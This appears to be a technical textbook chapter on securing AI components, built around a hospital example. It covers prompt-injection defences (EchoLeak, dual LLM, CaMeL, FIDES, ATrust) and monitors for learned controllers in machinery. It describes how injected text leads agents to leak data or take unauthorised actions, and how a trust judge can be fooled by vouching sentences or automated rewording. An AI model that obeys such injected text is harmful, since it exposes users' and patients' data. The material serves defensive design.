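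Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before it became public in June, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use, although the only known extraction was the researchers' demonstration.

Copilot read only what the victim could read, so limiting it to the user's permissions did not prevent the leak. The data got out because displaying an answer could open a connection to an outside server. The hospital's clinical application therefore shows drafts as plain text and never loads images or links in them. This works whatever the model writes, so the application doesn't have to recognise an attack.

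### What filters and warnings can do

Reddy and Gujral recommend better filters, as well as marking outside text with tags and telling the model never to follow any instructions between them. Both measures make attacks harder, but the tags are only tokens in the model's input, and the model may ignore them.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) measured how much such defences help on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with 629 attack cases. An undefended GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's instructions in 46.7% of cases, averaged across the four environments. Repeating the user's request after every tool result reduced this to 35.8%. A filter called PIGuard reduced it to 1.2%, but it also removed text that the agent needed for its ordinary tasks, and the share of those it completed fell from 70.9% to 49.3%.

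Even a rate of 1.2% is not a boundary, because attackers can choose what they send and try again. If a filter misses one hostile message in a hundred and each attempt is independent, someone who sends a hundred variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse any that worked. Anyone can download the hospital's model, so attackers could also practise on their own copy. The database's limit on lookups, by contrast, applies however a message is worded.

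*When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) warns that many developers treat filters as a primary control and so build applications that let users gain privileges they should not have. The hospital can still use a filter as an alarm. If the filter flags a message, a nurse answers it without a draft, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

### Separating reading from acting

A stronger defence limits what hostile text can cause after the model has read it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this for a general-purpose agent built on current models, but they describe six patterns for agents with a narrower job.

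| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Lead the model to pick the wrong action, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads outside content | Change the content of a step, such as the body of an email |
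| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Make the model misreport that one document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans with placeholders, and another reads the text behind them | Change the text behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Change the values that the program handles |
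| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the model made before the deletion |

If the component fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, that text can't change which actions it takes. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing that one address. A malicious calendar entry can alter the text of the email, but it can't add a recipient or a third step.

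The dual LLM pattern comes from the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, wanted an assistant that could read private email and use tools without obeying whatever a stranger wrote. At the hospital, it would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the hospital's instructions and a message number, but not the message.
2. It asks for a summary of the message. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and writes one.
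3. Ordinary software stores the summary and gives the planning model only a placeholder, SUMMARY.
4. The planning model requests that SUMMARY go into the drafts folder.
5. The software replaces the placeholder with the text and saves it.

The planning model never receives the patient's text, so the patient cannot instruct it. The second model can still write a false summary.

A simpler design uses one model and removes its permissions once it reads something untrusted. The model can start with access to email and records, but after it opens an outside document, the surrounding software refuses every risky tool call. Biba's low-water mark policy restricts ordinary programs in the same way. Brauchler urges developers to track how trust flows through an agent and build controls into its architecture. Removing permissions is probably the easiest control of this kind to build.

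Most of these patterns assume that the person making the request is honest and that the danger comes from other people's documents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the first prompt among the gaps in one of the best-known designs. At the hospital, the patient's message is both the request and the untrusted text, so the engineers treat the hospital's standing instruction, "draft a reply to this message", as the request and everything the patient wrote as data.

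### CaMeL

CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) combines the dual LLM pattern with information-flow labels. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it a break from two and a half years of very little progress.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls it. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the quarantined model's answers as variables.

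For the hospital, the program might have four lines:

- *message* = read message 4711
- *record* = look up the sender of message 4711
- *draft* = ask the quarantined model to answer *message* using *record*
- save *draft* for the sender's clinicians

The separation protects the order of the steps, but a correct program can still handle bad data. For example, if the program asks the quarantined model to find an email address in a stranger's letter, the stranger decides where the next email goes. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and the interpreter tracks which values each new value is derived from. The draft above is derived from the message and the record. The patient may not read the record, so only the clinicians may read the draft.

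Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or blocks the call. If the program tried to send *draft* straight to the patient, the policy would block the call because the patient is not one of the permitted readers of *draft*. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also prompt the user to confirm an action.

Two other teams have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In Zhang and Lu's test with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded either, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.9% to 33.9%. Both teams were presenting rival systems, and *SecureClaw* used adapters to fit CaMeL to the benchmark, so these figures may understate what CaMeL can do.

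Part of the loss depends on how well the model writes programs. With Qwen3-Coder, CaMeL completed 52.0% of ordinary tasks, while the same model without a defense completed 73.0%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and coding. But better planning cannot help when the necessary steps appear only in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the two-model design cannot do such tasks. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, includes many of these tasks, and CaMeL with GPT-4o completed none of the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

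CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. At those ratios, the hospital's 400 drafts would take a little over eight hours of computing a day instead of three. Its cards are idle most of the day, so they could handle the extra work, but a company that pays for every token might find it too expensive.

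The labels can miss flows of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL fails to label a value when the program skips the branch that would have changed it. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the record contains a psychiatric diagnosis. For a patient without one, the program skips that branch and the flag stays unlabelled, although its value reveals that the record contains no such diagnosis. Engineers can look for such branches in a program they wrote, but this is harder when a model writes a new program for every request.

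Text can also lose its untrusted label when it is stored. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies attacks that start with hostile text in a shared database and pass from one agent to another. At the hospital, a filed reply can later be retrieved as a document, so a reply that quotes a patient's message has to keep its untrusted label in the record.

### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, applies the same kinds of labels to an agent that decides on one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A more detailed version lists people. If the agent combines texts *x* and *y*, then

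- writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*), because anyone who contributed to either text may have influenced the result;
- readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), because only people who may read both texts may read the result.

The planning model works in a conversation that has its own label, which starts as trusted. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If an email has an authenticated sender and an untrusted body, the model can see the sender but not the body. It can then do one of three things with the variable:

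- pass it to another tool without reading it;
- ask an isolated model a question about it, and receive the answer in a new variable;
- open it, which adds its label to the conversation.

FIDES applies two main rules before a tool call. It allows an action with consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted. It allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Designers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body.

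These rules, applied strictly, would stop the agent from acting on anything it learned from an email. Costa and colleagues therefore add the type of an answer to its label. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model answers "yes" or "no", and the planning model reads that answer. Because the answer carries only one bit of information, a policy can let the agent continue. The isolated model then extracts the date and names into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without the planning model reading it. A hostile email could still create a false meeting, but it could not make the agent send a file. A hundred yes-or-no answers carry a hundred bits, though, so designers should also limit the number of questions.

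Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging five runs. The attacker knew which tools were available and planted instructions that named them. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. An ordinary agent with these checks in effect loses permissions after reading untrusted text, so the results also show how much work this simpler design can no longer do.

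| Ordinary tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES did worse on travel because many travel tools needed no trusted input and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file. Costa and colleagues had not optimised the system for cost, and every question to the isolated model adds a step.

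The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. The team labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a real organisation would not have that list. They also excluded attacks that changed only the wording of a result, without affecting the agent's actions or revealing secrets. Such an attack could change a dose in a draft, which is one of the worst outcomes for a hospital.

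FIDES also treats a reply to the user as harmless by default and checks only tool calls. EchoLeak leaked data through a reply, so an application that loads images would need to apply the policy check to replies too, which Costa and colleagues say is possible. Like CaMeL, FIDES tracks the data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Preventing such inferences would mean blocking almost every outgoing call once the agent had read a secret.

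### Letting the trusted set grow

Several systems from 2026 try to complete tasks that these designs cannot. *SecureClaw* lets the agent choose each step as it goes. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, though it stopped slightly fewer attacks than CaMeL, which stopped them all.

Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's design but check the whole program before any of it runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules on that map. The hospital could require

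AG(*send* ⇒ *approved*),

which means that on every path, at every point, the program sends a reply only if a clinician has approved it. If some path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model revises the program. CaMeL alone would notice the problem only when it reached the forbidden step, after spending time and tokens on the earlier ones. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

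ATrust goes further and lets outside text become trusted during a task. At the start, the trusted set *E*₀ contains only the user's request. After each tool call, a small model that Zhang and Lu trained for the purpose splits the result into segments and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. The related segments, in condensed form, join the set:

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ plus the related segments from step *t*.

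The agent uses a growing set of trusted information to choose its next step. If it is making a booking and a website sends it a verification code, the code can be added to the set while an advertisement on the same page is left out.

On AgentDyn, where CaMeL completed no tasks, a GPT-4o agent with ATrust completed 63.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 53.3% when undefended. The rate of successful attacks fell from 37.8% to 4.4%, and ATrust used only 9–16% more tokens than the undefended agent. For an agent that must follow instructions it finds while working, these results are much better than CaMeL's.

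However, the trusted set depends on a model that reads the attacker's text. When Zhang and Lu replaced their trained judge with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 23.7%. With Qwen3-Coder, a far larger model, it rose to 35.1%. Even with the trained judge, adding a sentence that vouched for the outside text raised the rate from 3.6% to 12.1%, and an automated method of rewording attacks raised it to 8.3%. A mistake can also affect the rest of the task, because the judge uses the text it has admitted as context for judging later text.

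Relevance is also a poor test of whether text can be trusted, because a false statement about a patient's dose is just as relevant to a question about tablets as a true one. The hospital could use a judge like ATrust's to keep unrelated text out of its prompts, but it should not give the component any permission that is safe only when the judge is right.

### Checking what comes out

Whichever pattern the hospital uses, ordinary software can check the model's output before anything acts on it. The strictest check allows only certain kinds of answer, which serving software can enforce as the model writes by blocking any token that would break the required format. The hospital's model can return only "routine", "today" or "urgent", whatever instructions a message contains. It can still choose the wrong rating, so the nurses' queue uses a message's rating only to move that message forward. A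 hostile message can still jump the queue and make the messages it passes wait longer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same idea to a medical chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor and explains the doctor's answer. If the model summarises the symptoms in free text, instructions from the patient can end up in the summary and influence the explanation. If the model has to fill in a form with no open-ended fields instead, it can't pass those instructions on. However, the form may have no box for an unusual symptom.

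Allowed values should come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. When the component needs the name of a medicine, the software lets the model choose only from the patient's current prescriptions. A dose is harder to check, because 5 and 10 milligrams may both be valid. The software compares any dose in a draft with the record and highlights a mismatch, but this check doesn't catch errors in the record.

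Authorisation is a separate check, because a well-formed request may still exceed the user's rights. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent at most its user's permissions, and fewer where possible. The hospital's five-minute tokens already limit each lookup to the patient who wrote in. If clinicians later use the component to search records, each search will run in the clinician's name. These limits stop users from exceeding their own rights but, as EchoLeak showed, they don't stop a stranger from misusing those rights through text the component reads.

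The last check is human approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, that people who aren't computer experts may not understand the commands, and that text can contain characters that don't appear on the screen. If each of the hospital's 400 daily drafts needed three lookups and a clinician had to approve each lookup, that would add 1,200 decisions a day. Nearly all of them would be obvious, and clinicians would soon approve them without looking.

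The hospital instead uses software to choose the lookups and asks clinicians to approve only the reply, which they are trained to judge. The portal removes invisible characters from each message before it reaches the model or the clinician. The clinician sees the recipient, the exact text, and the source of each medical statement.

### One hostile message under two designs

The hospital is considering letting the component also request repeat prescriptions, which a clinician would then sign. Suppose a message about knee pain arrives from Mr Adams's account. Further down, the message contains instructions for the model to fetch Mrs Brown's test results, request a strong painkiller for Mr Adams, and state in the draft that his doctor has approved a double dose. Mr Adams may have written these instructions himself or pasted them from a website without noticing.

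**With a fixed plan**, the hospital's engineers write one program for all messages, and the model only fills in values:

1. The software takes the patient's number from the portal login and looks up his prescriptions and recent notes.
2. The model reads the message and picks its topic from a fixed list.
3. If the topic is an older test, the model picks the test from another list, and the software looks up that patient's result.
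4. If the topic is a repeat prescription, the model picks one of the patient's current medicines, and the software places a request in the clinicians' queue.
5. The model writes a draft, and the software saves it for the patient's clinicians.

No step looks up a second patient, so the demand for Mrs Brown's results has no effect. The passage may lead the model to choose "repeat prescription" as the topic. The model can select the painkiller only if it is among Mr Adams's current medicines, and in that case the clinicians receive a request that he could have made openly. The false claim about the double dose may appear in the draft, but the software finds no approval in the record and marks the claim as coming from the patient's message.

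**With permissions that end on reading**, a single model starts with the patient's number and the hospital's instructions. It looks at his list of prescriptions and decides what else to fetch. The software holds back the message and any free-text notes until the model has finished fetching, then shows them to the model and withdraws every permission except saving a draft. If the model then tries to fetch Mrs Brown's results or request the painkiller, the software refuses and alerts the engineers. The claim about the double dose can reach the draft here too.

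The two designs stop the same harmful actions but differ in the useful work they allow.

| Useful task | Fixed plan | Permissions end on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from current prescriptions and recent notes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up an older test that the patient asks about | Yes, if the test is on the list | Only if the model happened to fetch it first |
| Request a repeat of a current medicine | Yes | No |
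| Fetch an extra test because of a medicine on the patient's list | Only if the engineers planned for it | Yes, before it reads the message |
| Order a test because a discharge letter asks for one | No | No |

The second design also encourages the model to fetch more than it needs, because it can't fetch again. More of the record would then enter each prompt and the full-text log.

The hospital chooses the fixed plan. Its messages all need roughly the same steps, so engineers can write and inspect one program instead of relying on a model to write a correct one each time. CaMeL failed some of its tasks because the model wrote an incorrect program. The engineers also keep the five-minute tokens in case their program has a bug. Neither design lets the component act on a discharge letter, so the draft only mentions the kidney test requested in the letter, and the nurse reads the letter and arranges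 the test.

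## Connecting a learned component to machinery

The hospital's model can only save a draft, which a clinician reads before anything else happens. When a learned component controls a machine, a wrong output can injure someone before anybody reads it. The output also has to arrive in time to be useful. The hospital has a standby generator in the basement that powers the operating theatres when the mains supply fails, and the maintenance team would like a model to predict the generator's breakdowns.

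### The Purdue levels

Operational technology means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The Purdue model sorts these and a plant's office computers into levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom to business networks at the top. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The third column applies the levels to the hospital's generator.

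| Level | What it contains | At the hospital | Uses for a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Vibration and temperature sensors, fuel valve | None directly, but the devices supply data |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one machine or process | The controller that starts the engine and holds its speed | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
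| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for directing one process | The generator's control panel | Early signs of a fault, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | The historian for the building's equipment | Maintenance predictions and advice to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Maintenance budgets and staff rotas | Language models and agents for planning, and analysis of security data |

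The agencies place predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The most important trust boundary is usually between levels 3 and 4, because staff read email above it and control machines below it.

A model's level does not determine how much harm it can do. If operators always follow a level 3 model's advice to shut down a machine, the model in effect controls that machine. Suppliers also make the levels less distinct by selling controllers with built-in AI. Some of these controllers need an internet connection, which can send data from the plant's lower levels to the outside world without its engineers knowing. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without a permanent connection and to insist on being able to disable its AI features.

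### The December 2025 guidance

The agencies recommend pushing data out of the plant to the model instead of giving the model standing access to the plant. At the hospital, the historian would send the generator's readings to a server on the office network, and the model would work on that copy. An attacker who took over the model would then have no permanent connection into the generator's controls.

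The guidance also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because they can invent plausible but false information. For any learned component, operators should set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, preferably before the system goes into use, when nobody is under pressure to keep a failing model running.

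The agencies want people involved in critical decisions, but warn that when a model controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before an operator notices it. A technician has time to question a maintenance forecast, but can't step in before a valve command that takes effect in a tenth of a second.

The guidance includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts an industrial generator's failures 30 days ahead. The company requires protection for the data, a log of every access or change, and alerts that operators can act on, with few false alarms. Data collection must not use more than 80% of network bandwidth. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15%, and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%.

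The bandwidth limit needs to specify which traffic it covers before anyone can enforce it. Suppose the limit is 80 megabits per second on a network that carries 100, and control messages need up to 30. If the limit covers all traffic, the model's data can use 50 when control messages are at their peak. If it covers only the model's data, that data can use the full 80, and total traffic could reach 110, which is more than the network can carry.

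The measuring period also matters, because short bursts disappear in a long average. A 10-megabyte file uses all of the network's capacity for 0.8 seconds but only 1.3% of it over a minute, so a control message due within 0.1 seconds could arrive late on a network that seems almost idle. The hospital applies the limit to all traffic, measures that traffic over tenths of a second, and has its network equipment send control messages first.

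The assessment gives no number for "rare" alarms. If a generator fails once every two years and a model that checks it daily raises a false alarm on 1% of days, there will be about seven false alarms for every real failure. The assessment lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. For a standby generator, a missed failure is much worse, so the hospital continues its monthly test runs whatever the model predicts. The hospital will stop using the model after one missed failure or more than six false alarms in a year. It cannot use the 25% target, because a single generator fails too rarely to measure the improvement.

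### One-way links

Even when the plant only pushes data out, the receiving computer on an ordinary network sends replies, and a flaw in the software that reads them could let an attacker in. A one-way link, or data diode, physically removes the return path. For example, an optical fibre can have only a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other. No software bug or stolen password can then make the link carry a command into the plant.

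In Biba's terms, the link stops low-integrity data from reaching high-integrity machines. It does not protect secrets, because an intruder already inside the plant can still send data out. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfer with audited staging buffers, where staff can check outgoing data. They are especially concerned about network diagrams and engineering settings, which would help someone plan an attack. The hospital's historian therefore sends only the readings the model needs.

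The sender on a one-way link gets no confirmation that a message arrived. If the generator produces 100 readings a second and the link loses one in 1,000, then 8,640 go missing every day. Sending each reading twice reduces this to about nine, provided the losses are independent, but doubles the traffic. Many programs wait for replies, so they need translating software at both ends of the link. Engineers cannot use the link for remote repairs, and updates have to enter the plant some other way. If staff carry them in on a USB stick, that is another path into the plant and needs its own check.

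The model's predictions cannot return over the link either, so a technician reads them on the office network and decides whether to inspect the generator. With 30 days' notice, this manual step causes the hospital little trouble. But a model that steers a vehicle has to send commands many times a second, so it needs a path to the controls and often runs on the same computer.

### Sharing a processor with a critical task

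Suppose a control task needs 1 millisecond of processor time every 4 milliseconds. On an ordinary operating system, a busy neural network could delay the task. A time partition reserves the millisecond for the control task, and a timer interrupts the network when its turn ends, even in the middle of a calculation. On a chip with several cores, designers can also give each program its own cores. A memory partition gives each program a region that the other cannot read, change or fill up.

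*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes using a hypervisor to partition a chip that balanced a pendulum upright. The neural network ran under Linux on three cores with 2 GB of memory. The safety software had one core and 256 MB, and only it could operate the motor. In 10,000 measurements, the round trip to the network took at most 3.98 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond control period. But 10,000 periods last only 40 seconds, so a longer run could well include a slower round trip. The safety software therefore checks for a fresh answer and takes over if none has arrived.

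Partitions are less effective at controlling how quickly memory responds. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If a neural network fills a shared cache with its weights, it displaces the control task's data, and the processor has to fetch that data again from slower main memory. The control task still gets its full millisecond but may not finish in time. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used can reduce this problem by dividing the cache and reserving memory bandwidth.

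Aviation guidance calls shared hardware of this kind an interference channel. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) looked for such channels in a Raspberry Pi 4, a small four-core computer. As expected, they found that the shared cache, the bus and main memory were interference channels. They also found that one core can disturb another's private cache. On this chip, everything in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core displaces an item from the shared cache, the private copy can be removed too.

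Engineers can time a critical task alone, then again beside programs that deliberately overload the memory. If a 1-millisecond task takes 1.6 milliseconds under that load, its reserved slot must be at least 1.6 milliseconds long. But this test measures only the worst interference the testers thought to create. Proving an upper limit would require hardware details that chip makers often do not publish. Khelassi and colleagues had to treat the Raspberry Pi's graphics processor as a single unit, partly for lack of documentation.

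Accelerators make a bound even harder to establish because, on many embedded chips, they share main memory with the processor cores and the sensors. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) reports that one type of robot controller fell from about 30 decisions a second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load, solely because of competition for memory. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second would cover up to 1.7 metres between decisions instead of 0.33.

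The interference also works in the other direction, with the accelerator delaying tasks on the main processor. *Ripple* (2026) describes a scheduler that estimates how much time those tasks can spare and limits the accelerator's memory traffic accordingly. The scheduler learns from past runs, so its limit is an estimate and isn't guaranteed to be correct.

Even the hardware partitions on NVIDIA's GPUs may not isolate a critical task well enough. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) says that these partitions have dedicated paths to memory, but *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) reports that they still do not control memory bandwidth accurately, and that a fifth of a GPU's compute units can use all of it. A small slowdown is harmless when drafting letters, but for operating brakes, engineers need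 a maximum delay that they can justify. A separate processor with its own memory takes up space and power, but it makes that limit much easier to justify.

### A learned controller with a simple backup

A perfectly isolated controller can still send a bad command on time. The Simplex design, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit to the computer scientist Lui Sha, addresses this with three parts:

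- a learned controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
- a simple backup controller that engineers can verify;
- a monitor that switches to the backup while the backup can still recover.

Ancel (2022), writing about small drones, adds that the monitor should be independent of the system it watches, simpler, and less likely to fail.

The pendulum shows how the monitor decides. Nesti and colleagues' neural network had 769 learned numbers, while the backup multiplied four measurements by four fixed ones. The measurements, written together as *x*, were two angles and the speeds at which they were changing. The team calculated a table of numbers, *P*, so that the backup should be able to recover from any state in which

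*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1.

The left side is a single number that grows as the pendulum approaches a fall. The monitor switches to the backup when this number reaches 1, and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. Without that gap, control could switch rapidly back and forth between the network and the backup.

One very bad command could move the pendulum from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one between two checks. To prevent this, the monitor should predict where each command will lead before allowing it. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because time was tight, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Leaving it out is reasonable for a pendulum but not for a machine that can injure people.

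*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that adopting the design does not prove a system safe. Engineers also have to analyse everything the parts share, including power, memory and sensors, and show that the monitor detects danger early enough.

### How early the monitor must act

Suppose a learned controller is driving a vehicle towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The backup simply brakes. The brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor decides, and then slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the vehicle needs

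*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres.

The monitor therefore has to act before the wall is 12 metres away. If it acts at 11 metres, the vehicle has only 9 metres left to brake and hits the wall at 3.2 metres per second.

The monitor's only information comes from its sensors, so it has to allow for their errors. The table gives the distance reading at which the monitor must act, with one assumption changed at a time.

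| Assumption | Reading at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Exact sensors, as above | 12 m |
| The distance sensor may read 0.5 m too far | 12.5 m |
| The distance sensor may read 5% too far | 12.6 m |
| The true speed may be 5% higher than the reading | 13.1 m |
| A new reading arrives only every 0.1 s | 13 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 22 m |
| The obstacle approaches at 5 m/s | 23 m |

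If 5% errors and the wait for a new reading occur together, the monitor has to act at 14.9 metres. A sensor's range also limits the vehicle's safe speed. With exact readings, a sensor that detects obstacles up to 30 metres away allows a speed of about 16 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues calculate such a limit for LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Their detector is guaranteed to find a distant obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough, so the safe speed depends on the shortest obstacle it must detect. Their guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, but not ones that approach.

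A monitor that acts very early will often stop the vehicle unnecessarily. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, a learned driver whose obstacle detection had failed hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs. Adding a simple monitor prevented every collision. But the monitor also braked when the obstacle was in the next lane, and the vehicle finished only one route in ten. Letting the monitor use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries raised this to seven in ten.

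### A sensor that both parts trust

The monitor can catch the model's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. In Nesti and colleagues' second experiment, which used a small rover, the learned controller and the monitor shared one LiDAR. If the vehicle approaching the wall had the same arrangement and its LiDAR overstated distances by 10 metres, the learned controller would not slow down. The monitor would act when the reading fell to 12 metres, but the wall would then be only 2 metres away. The vehicle would cover those 2 metres during the 0.2-second delay and hit the wall at full speed.

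If the controller and the monitor each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If they share a sensor that fails one time in 10,000, both will miss the obstacle at least 100 times as often.

Bansal and colleagues prove a similar result for shared software. Their monitor checks a learned obstacle detector. If the monitor also takes data from a program that feeds the detector, a fault in that program can cause errors in both. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the detector's fault leads to an unsafe decision, and *f*₃ the chance that the program's fault causes an error in the monitor. When the program and the detector are both faulty, the chance of an unsafe decision rises from zero to *f*₁*f*₃, which is 10% if *f*₁ = 0.5 and *f*₃ = 0.2.

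The paper allows the monitor to use lane boundaries because it treats lane detection as independent of obstacle detection. But in its simulation, one learned system detects both lanes and obstacles using the same camera and LiDAR, and the paper assumes that no sensor fails. A designer who cannot make that assumption should be wary of letting the monitor use lane boundaries.

A second LiDAR of the same model protects against a broken unit but not against a design flaw that both units share. *GURU* (2026) reports that the nuclear industry is most concerned about software faults common to every identical copy, and that its established defence is to use different designs. A vehicle could add a radar to its monitor and brake if either the LiDAR or the radar detects an obstacle.

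In *An Architectural Perspective on Securing Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, McClurg and Vriesenga suggest a guard that compares new sensor data with earlier data. At 10 metres per second, the distance to a wall cannot jump from 14 metres to 24 in a tenth of a second, so the guard would reject that reading. It would not detect a sensor whose readings had been 10 metres too high from the start. They also recommend that devices authenticate one another, so that an attacker cannot insert false readings or commands between them.

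### When stopping is the safe action

Writing for NCC Group, Brauchler describes a hypothetical factory in which a model shuts down production when it judges that lives are in danger. A faulty model could leave a dangerous machine running or repeatedly stop production without cause. Brauchler would keep the model but add a failsafe with fixed checks for conditions engineers know are dangerous, which would halt production even if the model detected no problem. For example, ordinary software could stop a press whenever something interrupts a light beam across its opening. The model could then trigger additional stops but couldn't prevent a necessary one.

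Deciding when to overrule a model that reports danger is harder. Brauchler would instead adjust the model until its false alarms are few enough for the factory to tolerate. This fits the agencies' guidance as long as the fixed checks cover every danger the factory must control.

The arrangement also depends on the machine being safe to stop. If a model stopped the hospital's generator during a power cut to protect its engine, the operating theatres would lose power. The hospital's link is one-way, so the model cannot stop the generator.

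### Tests on aircraft and robots

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup needs a safe way to keep flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a level 180-degree turn as the backup on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Their system blends commands gradually instead of switching:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

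Here *h* is the margin that would remain if the aircraft began the backup turn now, and *β* sets how sharply the system intervenes. With *β* = 1, the backup contributes 5% of the command at *h* = 3, 37% at *h* = 1, and all of it when no margin remains.

In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system passed all 14 tests. The aircraft still exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because it took a moment to respond to each command. To keep the aircraft within a strict limit, an engineer would have to set the system's limit inside it, just as the vehicle's monitor has to allow for the delay in braking.

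These flights do not show how the system would handle an AI pilot, which may make different mistakes. AI has flown the same aircraft, but under an older safety system. According to the trade publication The Air Current, that system monitors more than 200 limits and did not change when the aircraft received its AI upgrade.

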